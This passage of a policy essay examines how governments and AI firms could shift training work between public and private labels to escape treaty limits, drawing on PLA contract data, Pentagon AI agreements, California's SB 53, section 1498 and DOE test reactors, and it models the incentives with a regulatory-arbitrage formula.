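Article 3 of the Chicago Convention treats aircraft "used in military, customs and police services" as state aircraft. This depends on the aircraft's use, so registering it to a company in Massachusetts should not make it civil. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, took this approach in March 2006. In its view, an aircraft broke the Convention if it was presented as civil while carrying out state functions without the authorisation that Article 3 requires.

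A defender of the flights could argue that Article 3 does not mention intelligence services. That argument is weak for an aircraft with a prisoner on board, since moving prisoners looks like police work whoever does it, but it is stronger for a flight that carried only CIA staff or equipment. The civil label therefore gave the CIA a real but limited legal argument, and secrecy protected the flights where that argument was weak. In practice, the label mainly had to satisfy the officials who handled the flight plans, and they had little reason to ask who the passengers were.

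### What the Chinese military buys, and from whom

In all these cases the state had to hide the facts, because the rule still applied to the work once they were known. A treaty that limited AI training only by public bodies would be much looser. A government could openly route the limited work through a company, which the German navy and the Soviet Politburo had to do in secret. Whether it would want to depends partly on whether private firms can meet its needs.

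The best public figures on this are for China, where a policy called military-civil fusion encourages the armed forces to draw on the civilian economy. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examines who wins AI contracts from the People's Liberation Army (PLA).

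McFaul and colleagues collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contract awards that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. They used keyword searches and language models to find the relevant notices and extract details such as the winner and the price, and checked a subset by hand. They defined "AI-related" broadly, including language and vision models, autonomous vehicles, logistics systems and virtual reality. In total, 1,560 organisations won at least one contract. The researchers credited subsidiaries' contracts to their parent organisations where the subsidiaries named a parent on their websites, then looked more closely at the 338 organisations that had won two or more.

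Of these 338 suppliers, 243 (about 72%) were companies that report no state ownership, which the study calls nontraditional vendors. Two-thirds of them started after 2010. All 243 together won 764 contracts, more than either the state-owned enterprises or the research institutions.

The nontraditional vendors made up almost three-quarters of the suppliers but won only about 26% of the disclosed contract value, or $100.8 million. State-owned enterprises won $242.9 million and research institutions won $43.4 million. The average contract was worth about $170,000 for nontraditional vendors and about $747,000 for state-owned enterprises. Eleven of the fifteen most successful suppliers were state-owned enterprises or research institutions with established defence ties. China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned conglomerate, won 90 contracts, compared with 20 for the most successful nontraditional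 vendor.

That vendor, iFlytek Digital, also shows how much the categories depend on what companies say about themselves. It was a subsidiary of iFlytek, a speech recognition company that the US government put on its export blacklist in 2019. In 2021 iFlytek reportedly sold its shares in iFlytek Digital, but the new beneficial owners included iFlytek executives. The timing alone does not show that the split was meant to avoid sanctions. Still, an outsider who looked only at the list of shareholders would have missed the connection.

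McFaul and colleagues expect that many nontraditional vendors have indirect, informal or hidden ties to the state, and they did not try to determine which firms are truly private. Their data lack classified contracts and a set of notices from early 2023, and roughly a quarter of all notices give no price. The 72% is therefore the share of repeat suppliers in public records that report no state owner, and it would include a firm whose state owner was well hidden.

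The study's figures show that a military can already find hundreds of willing suppliers outside the state sector, so a government that had to move limited work out of public hands would not have to build a private industry from nothing. The study does not show a state using private firms to escape a treaty limit. No treaty stops the PLA from training its own models, and China's leaders want more competition in an inefficient defence industry, which is reason enough to buy from newcomers. The sum of $170,000 is also too small to train a leading general-purpose model.

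Rules that apply only to named organisations can miss other suppliers. American export restrictions cover several of the PLA's traditional suppliers, but the vast majority of the nontraditional vendors and research institutions in the data are not under US sanctions. A treaty that limited only the state laboratories it named would have the same gap.

### American contracts with AI companies

In the United States, private companies already develop the leading models, and the military is one of their many customers. In June and July 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded agreements to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI to develop prototype uses of their most capable models for national security work. The Pentagon may pay up to $200 million under each agreement. The companies had trained those models with their own and their investors' money, and they also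 sold them to the public.

Smaller firms adapt models for particular military jobs. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists examples from public records up to 2024. Its examples for command work, such as targeting and summarising reports, include systems from Scale AI, Palantir and Shield AI. They also include a system from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, and Project Maven, which is credited to the Defense Department and one of its agencies. Public and private developers were thus supplying tools for much the same work, so if a treaty limited only the public ones, the Pentagon could turn to its existing private suppliers.

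The agreements are not evidence of evasion either. The Pentagon goes to OpenAI because OpenAI has the models. It gains no exemption by doing so, since no American law caps the size of a model that a federal agency may train. But if a cap that applied only to public bodies came into force, these agreements could continue unchanged and would then act as an exemption, even though no one had re-labelled the developer.

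Of the four suppliers in 2025, xAI is now part of SpaceX, and Anthropic is in a legal fight with the Pentagon, which has designated the company a supply-chain risk.

### Buying the finished model

The hardest arrangement to catch involves no state money until the model exists. Calder raises funds from investors, trains a model far above the limit for public bodies and sells it to banks and hospitals. Six months later, the ministry of science subscribes on the same terms as other customers.

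It is hard to find a point in this story where a public body did limited work. The Council of Europe convention's rule on contractors covers firms that act on a public authority's behalf, but Calder acted for itself. Even if the newspaper printed every document in the building, it would not reveal a breach. The work was exempt, whether or not the ministry planned it that way.

A government that did plan it could partly steer Calder without losing the exemption. It might publish a list of the capabilities it would like to buy, without addressing it to any particular firm. Militaries already do something similar. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* examines the PLA's public requests for proposals, which are very specific about sensitive technologies such as gait recognition and deepfake generation. The likely aim is to attract commercial vendors from outside the traditional defence industry.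 Calder could read such a list, tell its investors that a well-funded buyer wanted these capabilities, and train a model to provide them. If the ministry also promised to buy any model that passed a certain test, it would come close to commissioning the work. Calder stops being an independent seller somewhere between the list and the promise, but it is hard to say exactly where.

Arms control treaties deal with this by forbidding states to acquire a weapon as well as to make it. Article 191 of the Treaty of Versailles banned the "construction or acquisition" of submarines, and the Biological Weapons Convention forbids states to produce, acquire or retain biological weapons. Under such a rule, a state gains nothing by waiting for a private inventor to finish the work. An AI treaty could likewise forbid public bodies to obtain any model whose training exceeded the limit.

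An acquisition ban would restrict governments' civilian work far more for AI than for biological weapons. A ministry of transport might have many uses for a general-purpose model, whereas it has none for anthrax. Calder's government could not use software that every bank in the country relied on. Governments would probably refuse such a ban, or ask to keep the civilian uses and give up only the military ones. That distinction would be hard to maintain because, as Simmons-Edler and colleagues explain, civilian and military applications are unusually close in modern AI, so armed forces can easily repurpose civilian advances. The drafters would also have to decide whether a subscription counts as acquisition when the weights never leave Calder's servers.

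Some states would not even need to pay. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list two language-model systems built on Llama, Scale AI's Defense Llama and the PLA's ChatBIT. The American company Meta trained the Llama models for its own purposes and released them for download, so neither the US military nor the PLA had to fund the original training run. Unlike a purchase, which leaves a contract, a download may leave nothing for an inspector to find.

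Better monitoring would not solve this by itself. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, assume that the main threat to an AI agreement comes from well-resourced states. They propose tracking AI chips through the supply chain and sending inspectors to data centres to count them. This would probably help inspectors find Calder's training run, since chips are as visible in a company's building as in a ministry's. But if the limit covered only public bodies, the run they found would be lawful. Scher and Thiergart also expect whistleblowers and interviews to be effective, and Biopreparat's history supports this. A whistleblower at Calder, though, could report only that the company trained a model and the government bought it, which would not be a secret.

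### When the company refuses

An obvious objection is that a private firm can refuse the work. A government that gives up its own laboratory comes to depend on managers, investors and staff who may not share its aims. A general can order a military researcher to continue, but not an engineer at Calder. On this view, outsourcing partly corrects itself, because companies are most likely to turn down the most alarming projects.

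Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the best recent evidence for this. The company sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a procurement measure for keeping suspect suppliers out of defence systems. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that a federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one on 25 September 2026 and that Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October.

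In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But the appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026).

A company can refuse a government, as Anthropic refused the Pentagon, though doing so harmed it considerably. But Anthropic had already trained Claude and become a supplier. The dispute was over how the Pentagon could use a finished model, not whether Anthropic should build one. Under a treaty that limited training by public bodies, the private training run would have taken place long before any refusal.

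The Pentagon had also signed agreements with three of Anthropic's competitors in 2025, and they could take on work that Anthropic refused. In 2018, Google decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven after its staff protested. Other contractors took over, and Simmons-Edler and colleagues list Maven as deployed. Google was later one of the four companies that reached agreements with the Pentagon in 2025. Krupp similarly turned down Blum's submarine scheme in 1919, then joined a version of it three years later when the navy asked.

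A government can also make it harder for a firm to refuse. In the United States, the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to fill defence orders before other orders. Calder also depends on its government for permits, power connections and visas, and may find it easier to agree than to go to court. Refusal is therefore a real obstacle only where few firms can do the work and the courts will protect a firm that refuses. The United States partly meets the second condition, but the first is less secure because several companies sell highly capable models, and a company that has released its weights for anyone to download can do very little to stop the government from using them.

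Still, the objection is right that this arrangement has a drawback for the state. The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. A government that takes this seriously will ask for more than a subscription, such as a copy of the weights, a veto over updates, or perhaps its own people inside the company. Each of these makes a refusal less likely, but also makes it harder to maintain that Calder is a private company working on its own account.

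## Firms that seek state sponsorship to gain an exemption

If a treaty bound only companies, Calder would welcome government officials in its building, a state veto over updates and a copy of its model weights at the ministry. Each would help it argue that its training runs belonged to the state and so fell outside the treaty's limit.

Suppose the treaty forbids private bodies to train models above a certain size but allows public bodies to do so. Calder, a private firm, wants to train a larger model. It offers to build a national research model for the ministry of science, signs a contract, and moves the training run to a data centre on the grounds of a public laboratory. When an inspector arrives, Calder's managers say that the run belongs to the ministry. They hope to sell the finished model, or something built from it, to Calder's existing customers, which are banks and hospitals, later.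 The exemption would be worth much less to Calder without those sales, although the firm might still learn a good deal from the run.

Calder can propose all of this but can't carry it out alone. Its government has to:

- hold an exemption that extends to contractors or partners as well as to its own staff
- sign a contract, partnership or site agreement that ties it to the run
- exercise as much control over the work as the exemption requires
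- confirm, when a court or treaty body asks, that the work is its own
- accept what follows from that answer, which may include the cost of supervision and the bill for any harm

Legislators can exempt a named partner, as New York's did with the Empire AI consortium, or exempt the state in general, which leaves contractors to argue about how far the exemption extends.

### Federal contracts under SB 53

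California's SB 53 has two provisions that a firm with a federal contract might use. One is an exception in the definition of catastrophic risk. The definition covers a model's contribution to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident, for example by giving expert-level help with a biological weapon. It excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". If the army lawfully used Calder's model in a war, Calder's safety framework would not have to cover the resulting deaths.

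This removes a source of risk from the assessment, but Calder remains a developer with duties under the act. The California Legislature did not specify whether a contractor's work counts as federal activity. Calder's lawyers would argue that it does when a federal agency orders the work. The state's attorney general could answer that the act deals with contracts in a separate clause, which would have little effect if every contract made a company's work the government's. Even if Calder won, some duties would remain. For example, a frontier developer must report any loss of control over a model that causes death or bodily injury, regardless of how the act defines catastrophic risk.

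The separate clause is section 5(d), which excuses a frontier developer from any duty under the act that "strictly conflicts" with a term of its contract with a federal body. This is fairly narrow, because having a contract is not enough and the developer's other duties still apply. If a federal agency forbade Calder to reveal that a certain model existed, Calder would not have to publish a transparency report on that model, but it would still owe reports on its others. A term that protected only a few technical details would probably not conflict, since developers may already redact what national security requires. A contract with a foreign ministry would not count and, on the wording, neither would a subcontract under a defence company.

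However, section 5(d) applies whatever the reason for the term. If Calder asked for broad secrecy and the agency agreed, the conflict would still be real. The main safeguard is that an agency has to be willing to sign.

SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a government contract. This weakness is tolerable because SB 53 mostly requires disclosure, and a company can fulfil most contracts and still disclose. In a treaty that capped training, the same clause would nearly abolish the cap for any firm with a government customer. A contract to train a model above the cap strictly conflicts with the cap, so signing it would be enough to suspend the limit for that training run.

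Two further provisions would help Calder less. Section 5(e) makes the act give way where federal law preempts (overrides) it, but a contract is not a federal law. A developer may also satisfy the duty to report safety incidents by following a federal rule designated by California's Office of Emergency Services. That rule must be substantially equivalent or stricter, and a developer that breaks it also violates SB 53, so Calder would gain little relief.

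### OpenAI's offer to cooperate

Six months before SB 53 became law, OpenAI asked the federal government for a broader arrangement. In a submission of 13 March 2025 on the Trump administration's planned AI Action Plan, Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, proposed a voluntary partnership between AI companies and the government, overseen by the Department of Commerce. Companies would keep the government informed about risks and useful capabilities, partly through testing at federal agencies' secure sites. In return they would get classified threat intelligence, "glide paths" to government contracts, and protection from liability. The protection would include "preemption from state-based regulations that focus on frontier model security". Lehane's example of such a regulation was SB 1047, a stricter California bill that the governor had vetoed in 2024.

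Lehane's stated reason was that state legislators had already introduced 781 AI bills that year, and that the resulting patchwork of state laws would burden American companies more than Chinese ones. On this view, the partnership would replace many state supervisors with a single federal one.

Lehane's partnership is close to the sponsorship route but requires less of the company. Calder has to claim that its training run is the state's work. A company in the partnership would still work for itself and would earn relief by cooperating, so the model would need no public purpose and the government would not have to order it. If a treaty allowed exemptions on such terms, a firm could probably qualify by changing only who was allowed to test the resulting model.

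Lehane conceded in a footnote that overriding state law would take an act of Congress, and Congress has been reluctant to pass one. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. California enacted SB 53 that September, and New York settled the final text of its act in March 2026, which suggests that the companies had not obtained relief from state law by then.

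OpenAI did better on copyright, where the same submission asked the government to preserve AI models' ability to learn from copyrighted material. *Does Copyright Law Lose to National Security?* (Shimel, 2026) describes what followed. In March 2026 the White House declared that it believed training on copyrighted material was lawful, but left the question to the courts. On 1 September the Justice Department filed a brief supporting OpenAI in the copyright case brought by the *New York Times* and others. Shimel has an interest in the issue, since he runs a publishing company that would like AI firms to pay for its articles, but he accepts that these events do not prove that OpenAI dictated the policy.

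### Section 1498 and the cost of sponsorship

American law already has a form of sponsorship for patent and copyright disputes. Under section 1498 of title 28 of the US Code, if a contractor infringes a patent or copyright while doing authorised work for the government, the owner cannot sue the contractor and can only claim money from the United States in the Court of Federal Claims. *27.201-1 General* (2026), part of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (the government's purchasing rules), confirms that the owner also cannot get an injunction to stop the work.

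Congress extended this protection to contractors during the First World War. *Immunities and Defenses for Government Contractors, Part 2* (2026), a guide from the law firm Wiley, explains that the Supreme Court refused in 1918 to protect a shipbuilder that was making warships to the Navy's detailed specifications. Congress changed the law within months, partly because of wartime production needs.

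A contractor must show that it used the protected work for the government and with the government's authorisation or consent. Courts have generally read both requirements broadly. In February 2026 a federal appeals court held that AeroVironment was immune from a patent suit over Ingenuity, the small helicopter it built for NASA to fly on Mars. According to Knobbe Martens' *Scope of Government Contractor Immunity from Patent Infringement Further Defined* (2026), the suit also covered an Earth-based copy called Terry.

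In an earlier case, *Sevenson*, however, the same court limited this immunity to contractors that needed a patented method to meet the government's specifications, excluding those that merely chose to use it. A company that copied a library of books to train a commercial model, then sold the army a subscription, would struggle to show that the army's contract had required the copying. Calder would have a stronger claim to immunity if it signed the contract before any copying and had the agency specify the training data.

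Calder would also want the agency's consent in writing. Government contracts have a standard clause authorising the use of patents but no equivalent for copyright, and according to the Wiley guide, consent usually has to be inferred from what the contracting officer told the firm to do. State ownership would be simpler, because section 1498(b), as reproduced by FindLaw, also covers infringement by "a corporation owned or controlled by the United States". If Washington bought Calder, the firm would not have to prove that it was acting under a contract.

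No AI company appears to have invoked section 1498 to defend its training. In July 2026 Anthropic (2026) answered a suit from the co-author of *Hacking World of Warcraft* with thirteen affirmative defences. The first was fair use, and none relied on work for the government. Other defendants may have pleaded differently.

The government has not offered the defence either. Its September brief in the OpenAI case was apparently its first in the AI training cases and has only advisory weight, according to Insurance Journal's *US Government Backs OpenAI in New York Times Copyright Case* (2026). The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026) connects AI with intelligence analysis, weapons and competition with foreign adversaries, and argues that training on written works is fair use. But the department's lawyers say in a footnote that they do not contend the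 government authorised any of the disputed activities, or that they were for its benefit under section 1498.

Shimel finds this too convenient: "OpenAI is public when it needs an exemption and private when the bill arrives." The simplest explanation for the footnote is that it is true, since OpenAI trained its models for its own business. The government also has a financial reason not to sponsor such training. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle authors' claims over about 500,000 titles that it had allegedly taken from pirate libraries. If a federal agency had authorised that copying, taxpayers would have faced the claims, which would have come to about $375 million even at the statutory minimum of $750 a work. A finding of fair use would cost the government nothing, and any developer could rely on it without a sponsor.

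### Test reactors without a nuclear licence

Nuclear power is a much fuller example of private firms working under a state exemption. A company normally needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety regulator, to run a reactor in the United States. Since 2025 the Department of Energy has been authorising companies' test reactors itself, and these need no NRC licence.

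Orrick's *Beyond the NRC* (2026) explains the legal basis for the exemption. The Atomic Energy Act requires a "person" to hold a licence, and the department is not a person under the act, just as a government agency is not one under New York's RAISE Act. Section 110a extends the exemption to facilities that operate "under contract with and for the account of" the department, which is how a private company can qualify.

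Congress also limited the exemption in the U.S. Code's *Licensing and related regulatory functions respecting selected Administration facilities*, which keeps demonstration reactors under the NRC's authority if they supply an electric utility's system or are run to show that they are suitable for commercial use. According to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), the result is that the NRC licenses commercial reactors, the Energy Department authorises research reactors and the Defense Department permits military ones.

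In May 2025 President Trump issued an executive order that classed new private nuclear reactor designs as research. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Streamlines Nuclear Reactor Testing* (2025) summarises his finding that advanced reactors under sufficient Department of Energy control are, for the time being, for research. The order adds that they must not produce commercial electric power. The test therefore requires both state control and a non-commercial purpose, so a company cannot meet it by signing a contract and then selling electricity.

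The U.S. Department of Energy chose ten companies in August 2025, with the goal of three reactors reaching criticality, the point at which a chain reaction sustains itself, by 4 July 2026 (Nuclear News, *The progress so far*, 2025). Antares Nuclear's Mark-0 reached criticality on 4 June at Idaho National Laboratory (U.S. Department of Energy, *Department of Energy Celebrates First Advanced Reactor Criticality*, 2026). Valar Atomics followed on 18 June in Utah, the first to do so outside a national laboratory (ExchangeMonitor, *Valar Atomics becomes second company to have advanced unit reach criticality*, 2026). Deployable Energy's Unity, under a successor scheme called the Nuclear Energy Launch Pad, was third, and Aalo's reactor was fourth, both before the deadline. Oklo's Groves reactor was fifth, on 5 August, at the company's site in Lockhart, Texas (U.S. Department of Energy, *Office of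 Nuclear Energy Celebrates Fifth Advanced Reactor Criticality*, 2026).

These were early tests. The Mark-0 gave off less than 100 watts of heat, about as much as an old light bulb. Kincer and Houghtalen (2026), who write for the advocacy group ClearPath and admire the programme, acknowledge that much work remains before it leads to commercial results.

The companies did gain speed. In the U.S. Department of Energy's *Department of Energy Celebrates Second Advanced Reactor Achieving Criticality*, Valar's founder, Isaiah Taylor, recalls that the site was empty nine months earlier. He also describes the reactor as "built and operated by the Valar team" and "built to make power". A critic could fairly ask whether such a reactor is the department's research or a demonstration of Valar's commercial product, which would fall under the NRC. The department could reply that a test which generates no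 power shows only that the physics works. That reply will weaken as the tests get closer to the commercial product, and Antares plans to produce electricity in a 2027 test.

Nobody had to hide any of this, because the president invited companies to take part, and the department took applications, chose the firms and approved their designs. The programme is therefore evidence that the sponsorship route works when a government wants it to, but not that the firms deceived anyone. It has still been controversial. E&E News' *Officials defend expanded roles for DOE, Pentagon in licensing reactors* notes that the NRC had historically held exclusive authority over licensing civilian reactors.

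The exemption also does not extend to commercial reactors, which the Energy Department cannot license, according to the Washington Examiner's *First reactor in Trump pilot program hits milestone*. Several of the companies expect to begin applying to the NRC later in 2026, and the department has promised fast-track NRC review for designs it has approved. The department's authorisation gives the firms an early start and some operating data, but they still need the ordinary regulator's approval before they can sell power.

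Calder would be in a better position than the reactor companies. Each commercial reactor is a new machine that someone must build and license, whereas an AI model is finished when training ends and costs almost nothing to copy. If the treaty limited only the training run, a research exemption would cover everything the treaty limited. Calder could keep the weights, let the contract lapse and start selling the model. A treaty with a research exemption would need a second rule for models that leave the exempt project, to serve the purpose that the NRC's licence serves for reactors.

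### Supervision by the sponsor

One objection is that a firm with a state sponsor ends up under more supervision, so it hasn't escaped anything. The reactor programme partly supports this. Slides on the NRC's website show that Antares needed approval for a preliminary safety analysis and then, in April 2026, for a final one before it could start the Mark-0. Under a government contract, Calder might likewise face security checks, audits and officials who could cancel the project, which is more supervision than a company faces when it only files reports with a regulator.

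How far a sponsor's supervision answers the worry depends on what the limit is for. If legislators want somebody competent to check dangerous work, a sponsor with engineers and a veto may do that at least as well as a regulator. If the treaty caps the size of a training run, close supervision doesn't make the run smaller. The other countries in the treaty agreed to the cap because they worried about the model, and a rival government's careful supervision would do little to reassure them. Sponsorship can also reduce what outsiders know. If a secrecy term displaced Calder's duties under SB 53, the public would know less, even though a federal agency would know more.

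A sponsor usually also wants the project to succeed. In the U.S. Department of Energy's *Department of Energy Celebrates Fourth Criticality Ahead of July 4th Goal*, Energy Secretary Chris Wright celebrates beating the president's target. The officials who approved the reactors worked for a department with a public deadline to meet, though that does not show that its safety reviews were lax. Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in the 1970s largely because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. A ministry that sponsored Calder's model to keep up with a foreign rival would have the same conflict of interest.

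### How to recognise the motive

Most firms' pursuit of government contracts can be explained without an exemption. The contracts bring in revenue, and defence contracts can also reassure investors and other customers. The best evidence on AI firms comes from Bowne's doctoral thesis, *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2023). Bowne surveyed and then interviewed decision-makers at such firms, and found that they regarded the US Department of Defense as an attractive customer, although they saw its contracting procedures as an obstacle.

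Firms in the study preferred negotiable contracts that the department awarded promptly and that let them revise a product as they went along. Standard federal procurement tends to fix the requirements in advance. Bowne recommends "other transaction" agreements, which the department can negotiate largely outside the standard rules. The survey asked how much firms valued various attributes, including quick funding, control of their intellectual property and a contribution to national security. Relief from regulation is not among the attributes Bowne reports, but the thesis predates SB 53, so it cannot rule out that motive today. The thesis does show that AI firms had plenty of reasons to want defence work before an exemption was available.

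The flexible form would suit a firm that wanted an exemption. When Calder negotiated the price and delivery date, it could also negotiate a secrecy term that conflicted with SB 53, or written consent to copy books. Both terms can have an honest purpose, so an outsider reading the agreement would find it hard to tell why they were included.

Timing would be a better clue. If Calder had ignored government work for years and signed its first contract a month before a limit took effect, an investigator should ask why. The payments matter too. A ministry's $1 million contribution to a $250 million training run is probably not the reason for the run, and a firm that pays the ministry for sponsorship isn't seeking revenue from it. The investigator could also compare the contract with Calder's earlier plans. If the ministry's involvement didn't change the data, the staff or the size of the model,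 and the ministry never used the model, the contract probably added little except the exemption.

Each of these facts could have an innocent explanation. Every start-up that sells to governments has a first government contract, and ministries sometimes buy things they never use. Documents would be stronger evidence, particularly if they showed managers discussing the limit before they discussed the customer. Lehane's submission links relief from state law to cooperation with the government, but it is evidence of what OpenAI wanted from federal policy, not of why it signed any particular contract.

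The most persuasive evidence would come from a change in the rule. Suppose the treaty's members ended the exemption while Calder was still negotiating, and the ministry offered the same money for the same work. If Calder then withdrew, it would be hard to believe that the firm had sought sponsorship for the money.

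## When changing the label pays

Whether Calder or its ministry would change the label depends on what the exemption is worth and what it costs to get. Lawyers and economists who study the same choice in tax and finance call it regulatory arbitrage. Pollman (2019), in *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits*, quotes the tax scholar Victor Fleischer, who defines it as exploiting "a gap between the economic substance of a transaction and its regulatory treatment". In Fleischer's example, a company that would otherwise incorporate in Delaware chooses Bermuda for the lower tax, while its business stays the same. Fleischer considers such planning rational as long as the regulatory savings exceed the extra transaction costs.

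Adding the risk of getting caught gives a simple model of re-labelling. An actor changes its label when

B > C + pF

- B is the benefit of the exemption, meaning what the actor gains by doing the limited work, compared with the best it could do within the limit.
- C is the cost of the change, such as legal fees, delay and whatever the other party wants for its cooperation.
- p is the chance, between 0 and 1, of recharacterisation. This is a decision by a court, regulator or treaty body to treat the actor by what it does and who controls it, whatever its formal status.
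- F is the penalty, meaning everything the actor loses if that happens. It includes any part of B that the actor has to give up, for instance by deleting the model.

In this formula, a 10% chance of losing $3 billion counts the same as a certain loss of $300 million. A cautious government would probably give the risky loss more weight.

### One example for each route

All the numbers in this table are invented for illustration.

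| | Outsourcing route (the ministry decides) | Sponsorship route (Calder decides) |
|---|---|---|
| B | $900 million | $400 million |
| C | $200 million | $120 million |
| p | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| F | $3 billion | $1 billion |
| C + pF | $500 million | $320 million |
| Gain from re-labelling | $400 million | $80 million |
| Value of p that wipes out the gain | about 0.23 | 0.28 |

In the outsourcing case, the treaty binds public bodies. A model above the limit is worth $900 million more to the ministry than the best one it could lawfully train. Having Calder train it costs an extra $200 million, mostly for Calder's profit and a second set of security arrangements. If a treaty body decides that Calder was really working for the ministry, the country faces trade sanctions and has to delete the model, but the ministry puts the chance of that at one in ten.

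In the sponsorship route, the treaty binds companies. Calder expects a larger model to bring in $400 million in extra profit, while government audits, delays and the move to a public site cost Calder $120 million. The last row of the table gives (B − C)/F, the chance of recharacterisation at which either actor would do equally well by changing the label or obeying the limit.

B can be large even when the change of label is slight. Fox and Goldin (2020) point out in *Sharp Lines and Sliding Scales in Tax Law* that law is full of sharp lines, where a small difference in circumstances leads to a big difference in treatment. If a treaty counted a firm as public once the state owned half of it, selling the state the last 1% of Calder's shares needed to reach half could free a training run worth $400 million from the treaty's limits.

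The compliance costs and fines under the EU AI Act may explain why firms would rather work around a law than break it. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) cites estimates that compliance can cost as much as €400,000 for some systems, while the highest fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide revenue. A firm that saved €400,000 by breaking the act and risked a €35 million fine would lose money on average if its chance of getting caught was above about 1.1%. It would do better to look for "avoision", conduct that obeys the letter of a law but defeats its purpose. Yew and colleagues give several precedents, including Japan's killing of about 330 whales a year under a research exemption in the whaling rules. By mid-2025 they had found little documented avoidance of the AI Act, but firms were still working out how to respond to it.

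The penalty deters only if it covers work the actor has already done. If Calder has an arguable case and the treaty body only tells it to obey the limit from now on, Calder keeps the model it has trained. F is then close to zero, so even a p of 0.9 would hardly deter it.

### Drift toward the looser limit

Now suppose a treaty limits public bodies to training runs of 10^26 FLOP and private bodies to 10^27. Ten state laboratories want to exceed the lower limit, and doing so is worth $275 million to each of them. They differ in how hard it would be to move the work to a company. For the first laboratory C + pF is $50 million, for the second $100 million, and so on up to $500 million for the tenth. (These numbers are invented too.)

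Five laboratories switch. If standard contracts and experienced law firms then halved all ten figures, every laboratory would switch. The treaty's stated limit would still be 10^26, but the effective limit would be 10^27. If the treaty exempted private bodies altogether, there would be no effective limit.

A higher p slows this drift. If F is $1 billion and better inspections raise p by 15 percentage points, each laboratory's expected cost of switching rises by $150 million and only two of the ten switch. Raising C by $150 million would have the same effect on these laboratories. A treaty might do that by requiring a firm to trade independently for several years before it counts as private. But a laboratory that was honestly privatised would also bear that cost, whereas F falls only on those that get caught.

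Neither barrier is permanent. A laboratory incurs most of C once and can then use its new status for every later run, and B will grow if larger models become more valuable. C can also be very low where the label depends on a contract. For example, Pollman recounts that before the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018, Facebook rewrote its terms so that its American headquarters, rather than its Irish office, would handle the data of 1.5 billion users.

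This has already happened in American tax law. *Line Drawing, Doctrine, and Efficiency in the Tax Law* (Weisbach, 1999) describes the old test for telling corporations, whose profits were taxed twice, from partnerships, whose profits were taxed once. The test relied on four features, including centralised management and unlimited life. Owners could avoid enough of these features to be taxed as partnerships without changing the business much, especially after the limited liability company was invented in the 1980s. Congressional staff later said the test could be called "effectively elective". In 1996 the Treasury abandoned it and based the main distinction on whether a firm's shares are publicly traded, which is harder to avoid.

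How far the drift goes depends on how easily one label can replace the other. Weisbach notes that if wheat and barley were perfect substitutes, a one-penny tax on wheat would send every buyer to barley. In a second example, ten businesses each face a $100 tax. Four avoid it, at costs of $30, $60, $80 and $90. The other six pay the tax because avoiding it would cost them more than $100.

In *An Efficiency Analysis of the Line Drawing in the Tax Law*, Weisbach (2000) models the problem formally and concludes that the law should generally tax an item like its closest substitutes. A state laboratory and a company with the same chips and staff are close substitutes in terms of the danger their models pose, which is relevant to whether a treaty should distinguish between them.

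One part of the tax analysis applies poorly to an AI treaty. Weisbach warns that a line in tax law can be too hard to avoid, since one business that spends $99 on escaping a tax wastes more money than four that spend $20 each. Cheap avoidance is tolerable in tax because a government can raise the missing revenue elsewhere. Under an AI treaty, the oversized training run is itself the harm, and holding another laboratory to a lower limit would not undo it.

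The drift would not stop by itself either. When a share is cheaper in one market than another, traders buy in the first and sell in the second until the prices meet. In *The Law of Two Prices*, Partnoy (2019) argues that a gap caused by regulation lasts as long as the rules differ, however many people exploit it, and that only a political decision can remove it. Partnoy cites an estimate that heavier regulation of banks accounted for more than half of the then-recent growth in shadow banking, which is lending by firms outside the banking rules. This is good evidence that activity moves to where the rules are looser, but lending can move simply because those firms win customers, without any bank changing its own status.

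The evidence on AI is thinner and mostly concerns developers' choice of regulator rather than ownership. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* predicts that some developers will choose the national sandbox (a supervised testing scheme) that looks least strict. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports OpenAI's warning that arbitrage will drive AI development to places with minimal oversight, but disputes the premise. A developer gains from moving only if the rules elsewhere are actually looser, and China, the usual example of a lax rival, has had binding rules on generative AI since July 2023, including security assessments before release.

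### Who enforces the limit on each route

The formula is the same for both routes, but different governments control p and C.

On the outsourcing route, the government that can most easily check whether Calder is really private gains if nobody checks. It is unlikely to report itself, so p depends on other states, which have to learn the facts, decide to object and persuade a treaty body. If the chances of these steps are 50%, 40% and 50%, p is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.1, as in the table. If other states were certain to learn the facts, p would rise only to 0.2, and the ministry would still be $100 million better off.

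Other governments may keep quiet because they value the country's trade or have similar arrangements. Britain and France probably chose to overlook Germany's submarine work in the 1920s. Nobody seems to have measured p for state-supported evasion, so the claim that p is low is an inference from these incentives.

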